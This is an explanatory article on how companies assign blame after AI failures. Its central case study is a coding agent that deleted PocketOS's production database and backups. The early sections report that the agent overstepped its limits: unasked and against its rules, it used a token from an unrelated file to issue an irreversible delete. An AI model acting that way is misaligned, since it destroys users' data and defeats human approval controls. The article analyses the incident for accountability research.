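# How Commercial Incentives Shape Blame and Reporting After AI Failures

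## How one AI failure can be given several causes

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, the first public explanation usually comes from a company that built, sold or used it. Such an explanation is an attribution, a statement of which cause or party produced the failure. Attributions have financial consequences. A carmaker may face a recall and a damages claim if it attributes a crash to its software, but it protects its product and its position in court if it attributes the crash to an inattentive driver. Often the company has also made automation claims, meaning product names, advertisements or public statements about how much the system can do without human help. Admitting that the system could not do those things costs the company more than blaming someone's mistake.

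Evidence is needed to show whether that pressure distorts what companies say. An attribution is biased if it departs from the available evidence in the direction that benefits whoever makes it. A company that correctly blames a user has not given a biased account, even if it profits from doing so.

The provider is the organisation that develops and supplies an AI system. The deployer puts the system to use, and may be the same organisation, as when a firm runs a taxi service with its own driverless cars. The user, such as a driver or a customer typing to a chatbot, operates or instructs the system. Staff are the employees or contractors of the provider or deployer, such as engineers and safety drivers. Any of these parties can contribute to an accident, and usually several do, because engineers tend to put more than one barrier between a mistake and serious harm, so several barriers must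 fail before serious harm occurs. A speaker can therefore truthfully name any of those failures as a cause.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental firms with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes and runs code without step-by-step direction. This one was Anysphere's Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the data.

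Some of the press muddled these companies. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrote that Anthropic operates Cursor. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, a report for ABC News, made Cursor a Railway product. Cursor's *Master Services Agreement* names Anysphere as the party that customers contract with. (SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere that August, according to The State of AI, and the product now goes by the name Grok Build.)

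PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account of the day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X on 25 April. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is Railway's unit of disk storage. To do that it needed an API token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task; PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single "volumeDelete" request. The volume held the production data, and nine seconds later PocketOS had lost its live database and every recent backup it could reach.

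The company's newest remaining copy of the data was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data by Monday. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch.

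### What had to go wrong

One possible cause is the agent itself. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and PocketOS's written rules prohibited it from ever guessing. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent produced a list of the rules it had violated, including a ban on destructive commands unless the user requests them. As quoted there, the ban covers commands to git, the tool programmers use to track versions of their code. Its wording doesn't cover a request to a cloud provider, though such a request hardly falls outside its purpose.

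The token's permissions made the deletion possible. Crane wrote that Railway gave no warning of how much the token could do and that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning unlimited. Railway's engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, answered that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or one project, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope. He also conceded that Railway's set-up process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". *Empty Pockets*, a post on The Daily WTF, a site about software blunders, went through the steps of creating a token and found no point at which Railway offered a choice of scope. The scope depends on where in the product the customer is. Even the narrowest kind of token could do anything within one environment. Crane was therefore wrong that all tokens were alike, but a narrower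 token might not have prevented the deletion. If the domains were production domains, a token just wide enough to manage them could still have deleted the production volume.

Railway then carried out the request at once. Customers could undo a volume deletion made on Railway's dashboard for 48 hours, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately. Within days, Railway made API deletions undoable too, a change that its *Undoable deletes* (2026) ties to an AI agent deleting a production database. Crane also wanted a confirmation step that no agent could complete by itself. The Daily WTF doubted that this was a fair standard, since most cloud providers treat a valid credential as proof of intent.

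The two companies' accounts differ most on the backups. Railway's *Backups*, a documentation page from before the incident, presents the feature as a way to recover everything stored in a volume. Crane found another line in the documentation stating that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, and concluded that the backups were stored inside the volume they were meant to protect. Abdelwahab says that the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable on screen, but that Railway kept separate disaster copies offsite. The recovery supports his account of the offsite copies, but it does not resolve Crane's complaint that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

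Crane's post does not discuss another safeguard that should have prevented the deletion. According to Cursor's security documentation as of May 2026, a person must approve each terminal command by default, but customers can turn this requirement off. The deletion was a terminal command, so either someone approved it, PocketOS had turned approval off, or the control failed. The Daily WTF assumes that PocketOS had turned approval off, and American Legal Blogger's *The AI Didn't Go Rogue* (2026) also blames a configuration that did not enforce manual approval. But a fault in Cursor is also plausible. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting meant to restrict the agent to reading until a person approves its plan.

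### Who named which cause

Crane asked readers to understand the event as "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". His list omits PocketOS, although its people had stored the token in a file the agent could read and had kept no recent backup outside Railway. He deferred the question of the model's responsibility to a later post.

Railway gave two accounts in two days. On the Tuesday, Abdelwahab admitted in a post that the token process was confusing and the delay was missing. He also recommended Railway's own tools for agents, and wrote that with one of them it is "not possible for an agent to go rogue". On the Wednesday, Cooper told ABC News that the cause was a "rogue customer AI" that held a token with full permissions and called a "legacy endpoint", an old entry point to the API that lacked the delay. This is a rogue framing, an account in which the system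 acts on its own against its makers' wishes. By calling the system a "customer" AI, Cooper also attributed it to PocketOS. He mentioned Railway's part last and described it as legacy.

Cursor seems not to have replied publicly. ABC News asked both Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026), had still seen no statement from either after the recovery. Cursor's position therefore has to be inferred from its *Terms of Service*, under which a customer who lets the agent run code without review is "solely responsible" for the results. The terms list data loss among the risks. ConductAtlas, a site that summarises such agreements, dates them to 13 January 2026, three months before the deletion. A clause like this assigns responsibility before any failure happens. It can also make the customer what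 the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over.

Anthropic would benefit from blame falling on anything except the model. Another company, ServiceNow, made that case without being asked. Its *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* says that the model "didn't fail" and that everything around it did, and ends by recommending ServiceNow's own product for controlling agents.

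None of these parties had to lie. The agent deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to delete, PocketOS left a powerful token unsecured, Railway executed an irreversible command immediately, and Cursor's terms put the risk of unreviewed commands on the customer. Any bias is in what the parties chose to include and emphasize, which is much harder to catch than a false statement.

Assigning roles also involves choice. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, records Cursor as the developer and PocketOS as both deployer and harmed party. But one company provided the model and another provided the agent built on it, while Railway, whose interface carried out the deletion, provided no part of the AI system. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, suggests asking who controlled each condition of the harm: who wrote the agent's instructions, who gave it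 access, and who made the request. At PocketOS, the agent violated its instructions but never exceeded its access, and in Brinsa's view access usually determines how much damage is possible.

### Contributing causes, but-for causes and legal fault

Much of the disagreement over what caused an AI failure comes from using "cause" in three senses. A contributing cause makes a harm more likely or more severe. A but-for cause is a condition without which the harm would not have happened. Legal fault is a finding that a party is legally responsible for the harm.

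The but-for test is the usual starting point in law, but too many things pass it in the PocketOS case. The database would have survived that Friday if the agent had not chosen to delete it, if the token had not been in the file, or if a person had been required to approve the command and had read it first. With a 48-hour delay on the API, PocketOS would have undone the deletion and lost perhaps an hour. The test does not rank these causes. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry whose summary an AI system wrote, attributes the harm to the agent's autonomous decision, which is only one of several but-for causes. The causes also depend on which harm is in question. The arrangement of the backups did not cause the deletion, but it was a but-for cause of an outage that ran past 30 hours.

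If automation claims played a part, they were probably a contributing cause. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation on "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from destroying production systems, and he told ABC News, "I thought we were protected." If PocketOS supervised the agent less closely because of such statements, the marketing helped cause the loss. However, Crane has an obvious reason to say he felt protected, and The Daily WTF found the same documentation quite explicit about where the protection stopped.

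The law uses different tests to assign fault. A product has a design defect, roughly, when its design makes it unreasonably dangerous and a safer design was feasible; a claimant would point out that Railway already had a 48-hour delay on its dashboard. Failure to warn means that a seller did not tell buyers about a danger it knew of or should have known of, and Crane's complaint about the token resembles this kind of claim. Comparative fault divides responsibility among the parties by percentage. If a court put a loss at $100,000 and found the injured company 40 per cent responsible, that company would recover at most $60,000, and in many American states it would recover nothing if its share passed about half. A defendant can therefore reduce what it owes by shifting blame to the user.

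These doctrines developed mainly in cases about injured people and damaged property. In a dispute between businesses over lost data, the contract would matter more, including Cursor's clause. The extent to which disclaimers hold is contested. Tiffany Brown of Tech Justice Law, an organisation that sues AI companies, argued on the podcast Margin of Thought that they do not shield a company whose product causes real harm. Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers. A court might one day divide the blame by percentage, but it would have to base the percentages on a judgment about duties, because the sequence of events alone would not determine them.

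### How to tell whether an account is biased

An account can be selective even when every sentence in it is true, so the only way to find bias is to compare the account with evidence its author did not choose. The best evidence is the audit trail, the stored record of instructions, permissions and actions from which an incident can be reconstructed. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that when AI companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what people had told it to do. Brinsa, who reports the remark, points out that the PocketOS case does not fit it neatly, because the agent went against its instructions.

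The agent's "confession" is no substitute for a log. Crane treated it as the agent going "on the record", but The Daily WTF objected that a language model asked to explain itself generates plausible text from the material in its context, which here included the rules. The confession is therefore decent evidence that the agent had the rules available, but almost none of why it deleted the volume. ServiceNow makes the same point, and had Crane show the rules file, the session log and Railway's dashboard record of the deletion on camera. The log can show which commands ran and in what order. Cursor's settings from that day would also help resolve the disputed question of approval.

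Few internal documents have come out in this case to show what the companies knew and when, but a thread on Railway's support forum provides similar evidence. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer reported in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that they had used the same volumeDelete request and deleted the wrong volume, which held production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. This reply is hard to reconcile with Cooper's first response to Crane on X, that such a thing "1000% shouldn't be possible". The employee had described the behaviour as documented, but once the PocketOS story had drawn millions of views, Railway attributed it to a legacy endpoint.

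An independent investigation is worth more than either account, provided the investigator has access to the records and no commercial stake in the findings. The PocketOS incident never had one. The Daily WTF had no evident stake but worked from public material, while ServiceNow saw the logs but sells agent controls. Without such an investigation, admissions against interest help somewhat. Abdelwahab's remark about the token process deserves more trust than his praise of Railway's tools because the remark could only cost his employer money.

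The last test is whether the harm would have occurred without the AI system. The customer in the forum thread describes the deletion in the first person and does not say whether an AI tool was involved, so it may well have been an ordinary human mistake. Railway's later notice of the fix also mentions "a runaway script" alongside an overeager agent. The API was therefore dangerous even without AI, but the particular chain of events at PocketOS probably did depend on it. A programmer with a mismatched credential in a test environment could have searched unrelated files for a token and used it to delete a volume, but few would have done so.

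## What theory predicts about whom a company will blame

PocketOS's founder and Railway's chief executive each put most of the blame for the deletion on someone else. Several lines of research predict this, but for different reasons. Companies may choose the explanation that harms them least, or the law, the press and ordinary reasoning may shift blame towards users and operators even when nobody plans it.

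### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when automated systems fail, the nearest human often absorbs the blame, protecting the technology's reputation. She writes that this can happen "accidentally or intentionally", so her argument does not depend on a company deliberately shifting blame.

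The idea grew out of Elish and Hwang's (2015) history of the autopilot, *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, which found that machines took over more and more of the flying while responsibility for accidents stayed with pilots. In 1947 a US military aircraft crossed the Atlantic under the control of a program on punched cards. *Time* magazine described an electronic "Brain" in command and a crew that played cards and read books. Yet federal rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this.

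Elish and Hwang call pilot error "the most convenient explanation for all parties except the pilot". In one early lawsuit, *Klein v. United States*, a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a jet, and the court blamed the pilot for not using the autopilot. In another, *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta*, the plaintiff argued that the crew had switched off the autopilot without knowing it, because the switch had no guard. The manufacturer, Bendix, won because its manual warned of this danger. Manufacturers sometimes lost, as in *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft*, where enough evidence survived to show that the autopilot had malfunctioned, but a crash usually destroys such evidence.

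Certification rules also make it easier to blame the crew. Under US rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if the pilot has three seconds to respond to a malfunction in cruise, or one second on approach. Elish observes that no certificate covers the handover from autopilot to crew. If the autopilot disconnects as designed and the crew then loses control, the crew is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

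Her main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost the software protection that normally prevents a stall. One pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The stall warning then misled the crew, because it stopped when the angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. French investigators listed the sensors, the feedback from the aircraft's systems, training and the crew's reactions among the causes. American news reports led with the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had known about the icing and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

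In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 crash and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that prosecutors had concentrated on poor training and the failure to follow up earlier sensor faults. A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023, and the new verdict isn't final because both are appealing. The verdict supports Elish's view that the pilots took blame that belonged partly to others. It doesn't overturn the investigators' finding that the crew mishandled the sensor failure, since the court was deciding legal fault. Airbus's response, *AF447 Flight* (2026), lists the earlier decisions by prosecutors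 and judges in the company's favour but omits that prosecutors at the appeal had asked for the maximum fine.

The 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant followed a similar course. Operators shut off the emergency cooling pumps because they believed the reactor had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored filters that kept clogging. Reporters, who relied partly on press releases from plant management, blamed the accident on human error.

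Elish also gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The press blamed the computer. She points out that the accidents came to light slowly, after months of inquiry, that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that the machine had not done what its designers intended. A moral crumple zone is therefore more likely when an accident is sudden and famous, a person was visibly in a position to intervene, and the system worked as designed. The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 test crash was in that position. A commentary published by Predictive Analytics World objected that blame had fallen on her alone, and not on Uber or the state that allowed the tests.

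Elish chose these few cases to illustrate a concept, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. She also writes about how the public perceives blame rather than what companies decide to say. But if she is right about those perceptions, the public will already be partly inclined to believe a company that blames the operator.

### Self-serving explanations in annual reports

Research on the shareholder letters that accompany annual reports comes closer to what companies decide to say. Managers use these letters to explain the year's results. *Attributions in the Board Room* (Bettman and Weitz, 1983) and *The justification of organizational performance* (Staw, MacKechnie and Puffer, 1983) both found that managers tend to credit good results to their own actions and blame bad ones on outside conditions. *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports* (Tsang, 2002) found the same pattern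 in 208 reports from Singapore.

Researchers have argued ever since about what causes it. The motivational explanation is that managers are defending themselves or the company's image. The informational explanation is that they are reasoning in good faith from what they know. They know what they planned and how hard they worked, so when results disappoint, an outside shock looks like the most likely cause. Researchers can partly distinguish the two explanations by comparing good and bad years for the economy. Managers reasoning in good faith should blame the economy less in good years, when it is a less plausible cause.

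The results are mixed. According to a review in *The Justification of Organizational Performance in Annual Report Narratives* (Frinhani Tessarolo, Sanches Pagliarussi and Mattos da Luz, 2010), Bettman and Weitz's data on bad results fitted the informational explanation, while their data on good results fitted the motivational one. Staw and colleagues expected a company's performance to determine its explanations, but did not find this. Tsang's data favoured the informational explanation. The review also cites the accounting researcher Walter Aerts, who found in 1994 that managers explain bad results in more technical language than good ones. Railway's use of the phrase "legacy endpoint" is perhaps similar.

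The informational explanation matters a great deal for AI failures, because an engineer who has watched a product pass thousands of tests may sincerely conclude that the customer did something odd. We can't tell from shareholder letters whether such a conclusion is wrong, since there is rarely an independent record of what caused a bad year. The letters show a consistent tilt, which falls short of bias as this reference defines it.

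### What crisis communication research advises

In Timothy Coombs's situational crisis communication theory, the harm a crisis does to a company's reputation depends on how responsible people think the company is. His experiments with Sherry Holladay found that people attribute little responsibility to a company for an accident caused by a technical error, and a great deal for one caused by human error, which they regard as preventable. A company concerned only with its reputation should therefore prefer "the system malfunctioned" to "our employee made a mistake". Similarly, the consumer study *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) reports that people react less negatively to a brand after an algorithm's error than after a human one.

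Blaming the user is riskier under this theory because it is a form of denial. Coombs's guidelines, reproduced in the encyclopedia entry *Situational crisis communication theory*, recommend denial only for rumours and for challenges to a company's conduct. Coombs also warns that mixing denial with apologies or excuses weakens the whole response. After an accident, Coombs found, a full apology protects a company's reputation no better than an excuse combined with concern for the victims, and it costs more.

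AI may make denial easier to get away with. Prahl and Goh (2021) reviewed 23 AI failures and the companies' responses, and identified a strategy that exploits uncertainty about who is accountable for AI. In this strategy, which they call mirroring, the company says that the failure reflects how the public misused the system. *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures* (Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues, 2025) tested mirroring on 586 Americans, using a fictitious airline whose chatbot had failed. The airline always blamed its customers. When the news story had blamed the airline, the chatbot or its developer, the airline's reputation averaged 3.5 on a seven-point scale after a cold denial and 4.3 after a sympathetic one. However, no participant saw the airline accept responsibility, so the experiment can't show whether a company would do better to accept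 responsibility than to blame its customers.

Coombs's advice to managers predicts what companies will do only if we assume that they know what protects them and act on it.

### A simple cost model

Suppose that a company does act on it, and picks whichever explanation has the lowest expected cost:

cost = L + S + p × F

After giving the explanation, the company expects liability L and lost sales S. The chance that logs, documents or witnesses will contradict the explanation is p, and F is the penalty if they do, counting fines, extra damages and lost trust. In this model, the company knows the true cause, and p is zero for an accurate admission. The figures below are hypothetical and in millions of dollars.

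| What happened | Explanation | L | S | p × F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product was at fault | Admit it | 20 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| The product was at fault | Blame the user | 2 | 5 | 100p | 7 + 100p |
| Staff left a safeguard off | Admit it | 30 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Staff left a safeguard off | Say the model acted alone | 25 | −5 | 100p | 20 + 100p |

In the first case, blaming the user saves the company 53, not counting the risk of being contradicted. Blaming the user remains cheaper as long as p is below 0.53, so the company would do it even if it thought the truth had a 50% chance of coming out.

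The choice is closer in the second case. Liability hardly falls, because the company is responsible for its own system whether an employee or the model did the damage. Sales rise slightly instead of falling, because a story about a model acting alone also makes the model look capable. The saving is 20, and the false account is cheaper only when p is below 0.2.

In both cases the break-even value of p is the saving divided by F. Doubling F to 200 halves the two thresholds, to about 0.27 and 0.1. But if F were only 50, blaming the user in the first case would be cheaper (57 against 60) even if the company were certain to be contradicted, so small penalties may not deter companies from doing it. The Paris court fined Airbus and Air France €225,000 each, which Insurance Journal equates to a few minutes of either company's revenue, though the families hoped the damage to the companies' reputations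 would count for more.

When the user really was at fault, p is low and the company's loss from blaming the user is little more than 7. The model therefore predicts that an honest company with a careless customer will make the same statement as a dishonest company with a defective product, as long as the dishonest company thinks it probably won't be caught. A company can also say nothing, as Cursor apparently did after the PocketOS deletion. This gives others no statement to contradict, but it leaves them to explain the failure.

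### Predictions by role and by audience

A company that sells an AI tool has the most to lose from admitting that the tool is defective, because every other customer has the same tool, whereas one customer's misuse implies nothing about the rest. Theory therefore predicts that sellers will blame users or the way the buyer configured the product. A seller that also uses its own tool should prefer to blame its staff, because an employee's mistake hurts sales less than a defect does, although Coombs's findings on human error would suggest otherwise. Amazon did this when it attributed an outage involving its coding tool Kiro to human error.

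The buyer of a tool has the opposite interest. An airline's passengers judge the airline and don't much care who made its chatbot, so admitting a defect in the chatbot does the airline fairly little harm, especially if it can make the supplier pay. We should therefore expect buyers to blame the tool or its supplier, as Crane did. Blaming them stops working if the contract puts the risk on the buyer, or if customers ask why the buyer chose that supplier.

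A laboratory raising capital has reason to prefer the rogue framing. Investors pay for expected capability, and a model that found its way around a restriction sounds powerful. Blaming an engineer who forgot a setting makes the laboratory look careless. This is the least certain of the predictions, because business customers may see the same story as a warning that they could not control the product either, and regulators may see it as a reason to step in. If the story cost 15 in lost sales instead of bringing in 5, the company in the second case would save nothing by telling it, even with no chance of being caught.

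The audience matters as well. Customers hear an explanation within days, before anyone outside the company has seen the logs, so p is low and the company will care mostly about S. Blaming the user or the model should be most common at this stage.

In court, the opponent can demand internal documents, which raises p, and L becomes the dominant term. Where comparative fault applies, theory predicts that a defendant will stress its warnings, its terms of use and the user's duty to supervise. It also predicts that the defendant will drop any earlier claim that the model went rogue, since saying the model acted on its own comes close to conceding that the product was unsafe.

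It is harder to predict whom a company will blame when it addresses investors. They want to hear that the product works but also that management is in control, and a manager who blames everything on outside forces admits to lacking control. Salancik and Meindl (1984) compared 18 years of shareholder letters from companies with stable and unstable results. Managers of the unstable companies claimed responsibility for both bad and good outcomes more often than the others did, and seemed reluctant to blame events they could not control. Salancik and Meindl read this as an effort to appear in control. An AI company with erratic results might likewise accept blame in front of investors and describe the fix, while telling customers that they had misused the product.

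A company that gives different accounts to different audiences, as Railway did after the PocketOS deletion, risks an opponent using each account to contradict the others.

### What an automation claim changes

Advertising a product as automated raises the cost of admitting a fault in it. Customers who paid for a system that was supposed to need no supervision may want refunds if it needs a great deal, and the company may face a legal claim for misleading them as well as one for the accident. If the company in the first case had advertised this way, admission might cost it 60 in lost sales instead of 40. Admission would then cost 80 in total, and blaming the user would be cheaper until p reached 0.73.

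But the advertisement also makes blaming the user harder to defend, because the user's lawyer can argue that the user did what it encouraged, as plaintiffs have in litigation over Tesla's Autopilot. If that raises p from 0.4 to 0.6, the company will still blame the user (67 against 80). If it raises p to 0.8, the company should admit the fault (87 against 80). The theory does not determine which effect is larger, but it predicts that advertising claims raise the stakes on both sides and that companies will try to get the benefit of a claim without weakening their defence.

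The obvious way to do that is to attach a warning. In 2015 Elon Musk said that Tesla's Autosteer was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off", but also that drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. Elish quotes these remarks as an example of a company leaving all the responsibility with the human while emphasising the system's autonomy elsewhere. Tesla's warning has the same effect as Bendix's manual. It may also be sound advice, and a company that sells a system needing supervision ought to say so.

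Sometimes someone outside the company makes the claim. Elish contrasts the blame put on the Flight 447 pilots with a 1986 newspaper article in which an aviation expert, rather than Airbus, said an earlier Airbus plane would be "smart enough to protect the airplane and the people aboard it" from pilots' mistakes. Such praise can make users overconfident without giving their lawyers anything to use against the maker.

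### Why accuracy may pay

The model treats each failure as a single event, but most companies want to sell to the same customers again, and customers talk to one another. A company that blames users for a defect and doesn't fix it will have more failures, and Coombs found that people hold a company more responsible when it has had a similar crisis before. This discourages companies from lying about a fault that will recur, but less than it might seem, because a company can blame the user in public and repair the product anyway, as Railway did.

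Accepting blame can also bring direct benefits. *Mea Culpa*, a study by the psychologist Larissa Tiedens and colleagues that CFO magazine covered in 2004, found that companies which blamed themselves for bad results in shareholder letters had higher share prices a year later. The reasoning is that management can correct a problem it helped cause. But better-run companies may be more willing to criticise themselves, so the candour need not have caused the higher prices. A review of crisis research published by the Institute for Public Relations lists being first to report one's own crisis as a practice supported by consistent evidence.

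The penalties for misstatement can be large. AI Standard of Care, a website about AI liability, lists a $200 million settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission among Boeing's costs from the 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice because of its automated flight controls. The regulator objected in part to a press release after the first crash, in which Boeing selectively cited findings that pointed to pilots and maintenance. Boeing later admitted in court that the aircraft had an unsafe condition. This is close to the first case in the table, with the company losing the gamble. The settlement was still less than a tenth of the $2.5 billion that Boeing agreed to pay in a 2021 deal with prosecutors.

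Lawsuits also bring out internal documents, and a company's lawyers know this when they approve its first statement. AI systems often keep more detailed records than a 1960s autopilot did, so p should be higher than it was for Bendix. But the company usually holds those records, and they may never become public if a case settles early. Elish and Hwang report that autopilot makers fight nearly every claim and admit no fault in the few they settle.

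Finally, users do make mistakes. Operators at Three Mile Island did shut off the pumps, and the pilot in *Klein* had left the autopilot off. When Google published accident records for its self-driving cars between 2015 and 2017, it blamed human drivers for all but one of the accidents. Elish suggests that some of the many rear-end collisions may have happened because the cars drove more cautiously than people expected, but it is just as possible that the drivers behind weren't paying attention. If users cause most failures of a mature product, a company that blames them for most failures is mostly right.

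### Evidence that would separate the two views

Comparing failures that have the same cause but involve different incentives is a better test than counting how often companies blame users, because both views predict that they often will. If sellers and buyers of the same tool explain the same kind of failure differently, each in their own favour, the facts alone can't explain the difference. The informational explanation still might, because sellers and buyers see different parts of what happened. It is less plausible when a single company, with the same information both times, tells customers one thing and a court another.

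The direction of companies' errors is also evidence of whether incentives shaped their accounts. Honest companies will sometimes get the cause wrong, but they should mistakenly blame themselves about as often as they mistakenly blame others, at least after reading the logs. If logs and investigations repeatedly show that companies were more at fault than they said, incentives are a likelier explanation than honest mistakes.

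A third kind of evidence comes from differences in p. Strategic companies should give less self-serving accounts where someone is likely to check them, while sincere companies' accounts should stay the same. Frinhani Tessarolo and colleagues describe two studies of annual reports that made roughly this comparison and got opposite results. Clapham and Schwenk (1991) looked at heavily regulated companies, whose regulators could easily spot a self-serving excuse, and still found the usual self-serving pattern, which suggests sincerity. Aerts (2005) found that companies listed on a stock exchange were more defensive about bad results than unlisted ones, which suggests that managers were responding to their investors. Mandatory crash reports and court records allow a similar comparison for AI, but the logs that become public come disproportionately from disputed cases, and people are more likely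 to dispute an account that is false.

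## Experiments on automation marketing and on whom people blame

Advertising a product as automated may help or hurt a company that later blames the user, depending on how much the advertising changes what users do and on whom customers and juries blame after a failure. Researchers have mostly studied these questions separately. Road safety specialists have tested how product names affect drivers, and psychologists have tested how people divide blame between a person and a machine.

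### What drivers infer from a name

Most of the research on names concerns driver assistance, automation that steers and brakes but needs constant human supervision. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers. In 2018 the institute asked a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers which activities would be safe while such a system was running. Each driver heard two of five product names, picked at random and given without the carmaker's name: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, and Traffic Jam Assist, which Audi and Acura used.

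For every activity, more people thought it was safe with "Autopilot" than with any other name. In figures the institute released in 2019, 48% of those asked about Autopilot thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each other name. Six per cent thought they could safely take a nap, compared with 3% for the others. The other four names differed much less from one another. The hands-free answers were roughly the reverse of how the systems worked, since Super Cruise checked attention by watching the driver's eyes, while Autopilot required the driver to move the steering wheel from time to time.

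Tesla objected that the survey did not represent Tesla owners or people with experience of Autopilot. The objection is fair if the survey is used to estimate how many owners hold these beliefs, because few of the drivers surveyed had ever driven a car with such a system, and owners also see warnings in the car. It is weaker against the finding that the name itself misleads, because the random assignment of names rules out most other explanations, and buyers usually know the name before they read any warning.

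The British government also commissioned the polling company Ipsos to find out what the public understands by automation marketing terms, because it is deciding which ones to reserve for vehicles that really drive themselves. *What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026) reports on an online Ipsos survey of 2,186 adults aged 16 to 75, conducted in March 2025. About half either wrongly believed that they could buy a self-driving car in the UK or did not know. Those who believed it mostly named Tesla.

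Most people knew that a driver using Autopilot or Tesla's Full Self-Driving may not sleep, watch television or use a hand-held phone. They were less sure whether the driver may take their hands off the wheel. Autopilot again caused the most confusion about that, while Full Self-Driving caused the most about the other activities. Tesla now sells Full Self-Driving as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and Ipsos tested both names. Fewer people gave wrong answers about particular activities when the name included "Supervised", but answers about how much attention the driver must pay and who is legally responsible hardly changed.

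For driver assistance brands like these, more people correctly answered questions about legal responsibility than questions about attention. Some drivers evidently know that they will be legally responsible for a crash but not what they must do to prevent one. A company that blames such a driver can truthfully say that the driver knew who was responsible.

Marketing does not explain all of the confusion. People were wrong more often about how much attention ordinary cruise control requires than about who would be responsible for a minor collision with Autopilot on. More than half wrongly described what Lane Keeping Assist does, although its name does not exaggerate its abilities.

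### Whether experience corrects the belief

In the Ipsos results, people who had driven a car with at least one assistance feature were more likely to belong to a group that Moss and colleagues call "The Confident but Mistaken", who say they understand the technology but get the answers wrong. Tesla's objection implies that people who have used these systems should understand them better, which these results do not support. However, Ipsos counted features as simple as a lane departure warning, so many of these drivers may never have used anything like Autopilot.

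An experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity set up by American motoring clubs, put participants in a position closer to a car owner's. In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) trained people to use the driver assistance system in a production car, then had them drive it on a freeway for about 35 minutes. The researchers told some participants that the system was called "DriveAssist" and gave them training that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. They told others that the same system was called "AutonoDrive" and stressed its capabilities and how much work it would save. Both versions of the training contained the same basic safety information. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of six conditions, pairing one of the two names with a printed guide,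 a video or an in-person demonstration on the road.

Nearly all participants understood that they had to pay continuous attention. But the AutonoDrive group tended to be more confident in the system, including on points that the training had not covered, and was more willing to do distracting or risky things while using it. These differences often persisted after the drive. Driving sometimes made participants more confident that the system could handle dangerous situations beyond its capabilities.

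These results concern what drivers believed and said they would do. The type of training also affected behaviour on the road. Participants who received a demonstration kept their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals for longest. They were also the least likely to react promptly when the system unexpectedly handed back control, although they rated their training as more useful than the other groups did. Many buyers first encounter such a system through a demonstration, and salespeople may be worse teachers than researchers. Singer and Jenness cite blind interviews with salespeople for six car brands in the Boston area, many of whom described safety-critical systems inadequately or inaccurately.

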